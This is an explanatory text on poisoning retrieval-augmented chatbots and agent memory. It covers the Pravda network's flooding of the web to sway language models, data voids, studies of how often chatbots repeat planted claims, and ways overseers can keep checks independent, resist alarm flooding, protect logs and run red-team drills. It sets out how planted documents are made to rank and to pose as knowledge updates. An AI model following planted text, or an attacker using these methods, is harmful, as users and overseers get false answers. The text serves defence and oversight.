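Many chatbots look up documents when a user asks a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software typically turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If q is the question's list and d a document's, a common measure of how well they match is

score = q·d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The software picks the k documents with the highest scores and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from the question and the documents together.

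Anyone who can add a document to the collection the model retrieves from can change an answer without altering the weights, so the model's file still matches its hash. The attacker's document has to rank among the top k retrieved for the question, and its text has to lead the model to the false answer.

A large collection gives little protection, because the model receives only k documents whatever the collection's size. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that when five false texts for each target question were added to a collection of 2.68 million, the model gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing and filtering out unusually unpredictable text were not enough to stop the attack.

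If an attacker plants only one text, the model may also receive accurate documents that contradict it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) nevertheless reports effective attacks with one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a planted document that looks like an update to existing knowledge and gives the model no instructions. The disguise is sensible because people use retrieval partly to replace outdated facts. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights or test the attack on the target system. In all three cases the researchers chose the questions in advance, so the results don't show how often a planted document would affect questions the attacker had not anticipated.

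Retrieval poisoning is easier to repair than model poisoning. Once staff delete the poisoned document, later searches can't retrieve it, and the model doesn't need retraining. To identify the document, staff need a log of which documents the software retrieved for each answer.

Some agents also save notes from one session and look them up in the next. A false note can mislead the agent just as a planted document can, but it can be harder to trace because the agent may have written it after reading a malicious web page that has since disappeared. Recording where each note came from would help, as would letting staff read and delete notes.

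Suppose the haulage company gives its clerks an assistant that answers questions from a shared folder, and somebody adds a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank account. A clerk asks for the account number, then opens the folder to check the answer and finds the notice. Although the clerk was careful, the check only confirms the error because it relies on the same folder the assistant used. Calling the phone number in the original contract would probably expose the error.

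### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots in this way involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) and cited an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of the English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspect that the network's real purpose is "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with text so that language models repeat it.

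NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34 per cent repeated the claim, some with a caveat, and 48 per cent refuted it. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link, although two of the chatbots don't cite sources.

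Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to the network. Only four of those 34 used the link to support the claim. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions about stories that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers found little evidence of grooming and attribute the results to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information available.

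Their result is a useful corrective, though it rests on only 13 questions. But data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, because a network that publishes on topics nobody else covers would have the most success in those gaps. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create a data void on purpose.

Other tests also found few citations of the network. Maristany de las Casas (2025) reports in *Talking points* that 18 per cent of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. In a 2026 investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named the network as a source in two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

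Results are worse when researchers deliberately look for data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Both models repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. Of the answers that repeated it, Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so these rates do not represent what an ordinary user sees.

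Estimates of public exposure are even less reliable. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The calculation uses the 18 per cent figure from Maristany de las Casas, but two-thirds of the questions in that study were biased or malicious. Using the 11 per cent found for neutral questions would lower the estimate to about 310,000, which would still include answers that cited a Russian source to refute it.

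It is unclear whether the network has changed any model's weights. When an answer links to one of the network's pages, that suggests the model retrieved the page from the web. A false answer without a link could come from training data, another site or the wording of the question. A developer could narrow down the cause by asking the same question with web search switched off.

Some developers exclude the network's sites from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed them along with other sites under EU sanctions. Lists of excluded sites need constant updating because new sites keep appearing, and NewsGuard points out that the same claims remain available from the outlets that the network copies.

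### Counting origins instead of pages

A reviewer who checks an answer online may find another copy of the page that misled the chatbot. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and 133 were in the English edition. A reviewer who treats Wikipedia as an independent source could be reading the same report twice, although a link to the network doesn't make an article wrong.

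The value of a confirmation depends on how often the source would also confirm a wrong answer:

odds after = odds before × P(confirms if right) / P(confirms if wrong)

Suppose a chatbot's answer has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and a reviewer checks it against an independent reference that confirms 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the reference confirms the answer, the chance that it is right rises to 99.4 per cent. But a reference that copies the chatbot's source might confirm 95 per cent of wrong answers too. Its confirmation would then leave the chance at 90 per cent, as would confirmation from ten more copies, though the reviewer may feel more certain.

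Blocking known bad sites doesn't necessarily restore independence. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the false or contested claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims.

Asking the same model again is no better. When researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes. Claude's answer was more useful to a reviewer because it added that every report it had found traced back to Russia's defence ministry. A reviewer who knows this can look for a report that doesn't depend on the ministry. Chatbots often leave out the source, however. In a study by the think tank Demos of another Russian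 outlet, 31 per cent of 3,000 answers used the outlet's claims without mentioning where they came from, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

Separate data sources cost money to maintain, and they sometimes disagree for harmless reasons, which creates extra work. They also have to be separate in practice. For example, checking an invoice against its order works only if the contractor can't create orders. A delivery note signed by someone at the depot would add evidence that neither the contractor nor the accounts staff produced.

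### Misleading explanations and false alarms

Overseers often rely on an explanation of why the model gave an output. At the eye clinic, software might highlight the part of the scan that most affected the diagnosis. Ditz and colleagues cite research in which attackers manipulated such explanations to hide what a model's output really depended on. The explanation given for a marked invoice might be the amount and the supplier's name when the decision actually depended on the mark.

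A reviewer can test a model's explanation of its decision by changing the input. If the explanation is that the amount and the name determined the answer, changing only the layout should not change the answer. Each test requires running the model again, so this method suits a few high-stakes decisions better than 600 invoices a day. It can also miss a factor that nobody thought to vary.

False alarms undermine oversight by using up attention. Alyukov and colleagues mention Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk false claims. An attacker could similarly send the haulage company hundreds of harmless invoices that don't quite match their orders. The clerk normally has 30 mismatches a day and can check 160 at three minutes each. If 300 more arrived in a day, a false invoice among the 330 would have only a 48 per cent chance of a proper check.

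Raising the alarm threshold would leave the clerk fewer alarms to review, but that might be what the attacker wants. The company could instead group similar alarms, limit how many invoices one sender can submit in a day, and hold any invoices the clerk doesn't get to. Honest suppliers would then sometimes wait longer to be paid.

### Insiders, logs and drills

An overseer can be the attacker. Someone might take the job to do damage, or an honest overseer might later give in to a bribe or a threat. An outsider using stolen credentials leaves the same record as a dishonest overseer, because in both cases an authorised person appears in the log taking a permitted action.

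Less dramatic conflicts of interest are probably more common. At the eye clinic, the doctors both use the AI system and oversee it. Ditz and colleagues point out that a doctor who reports a fault may also have to reveal that they followed the wrong advice. The haulage company's finance director has a similar conflict because they signed the release record for the model they would later have to withdraw.

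Separating duties reduces both risks. The company could have one person label invoices, another create orders and a third approve payments, and give somebody other than the director the power to suspend the model. An insider would then need an accomplice for most frauds. This takes staff time and slows routine work, and a firm with three people in accounts may not be able to do it fully. An outside accountant who reviews a sample each month would be a cheaper partial substitute. Staff also need a way to report threats or bribes without going through their own manager, who may be involved.

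Logs help only if the people and systems they cover can't edit them. The haulage company could have the software around the model, not the model itself, send each entry to a separate server where neither the agent nor the clerks can change or delete it. Somebody outside the accounts team should run that server. But such a log collects sensitive information in one place and makes mistakes hard to remove. A hospital would have to encrypt the entries, restrict who can read them, and plan how to delete patients' data when the retention period ends. Protecting a log also doesn't correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

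People affected by a system can supply evidence that the system didn't produce. At the eye clinic, a patient may describe symptoms that don't fit the AI system's diagnosis, and Ditz and colleagues treat this conversation as an important signal for oversight. Reports should reach the overseers directly. If the hospital used a chatbot to sort complaints about its triage model, and both relied on the same poisoned guidance, the chatbot might mark valid complaints as unfounded. A direct channel needs staff, and attackers can flood it, so the staff need to group duplicates and verify the serious reports.

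Drills can show whether these arrangements work. Ditz and colleagues recommend fake phishing emails, role-play, and red teams, which are independent groups that attack a system as a real adversary would. The haulage company could plant a false bank notice in a test copy of its shared folder and see whether a clerk phones the supplier or relies on the notice alone. It could also have a manager ask a clerk to skip a check, to see whether the clerk refuses and reports the request. Drills take time from real work, and staff who feel tricked may become less willing to report their own mistakes. The company should announce that drills will happen, without giving dates, and use the results to fix procedures instead of punishing whoever failed.
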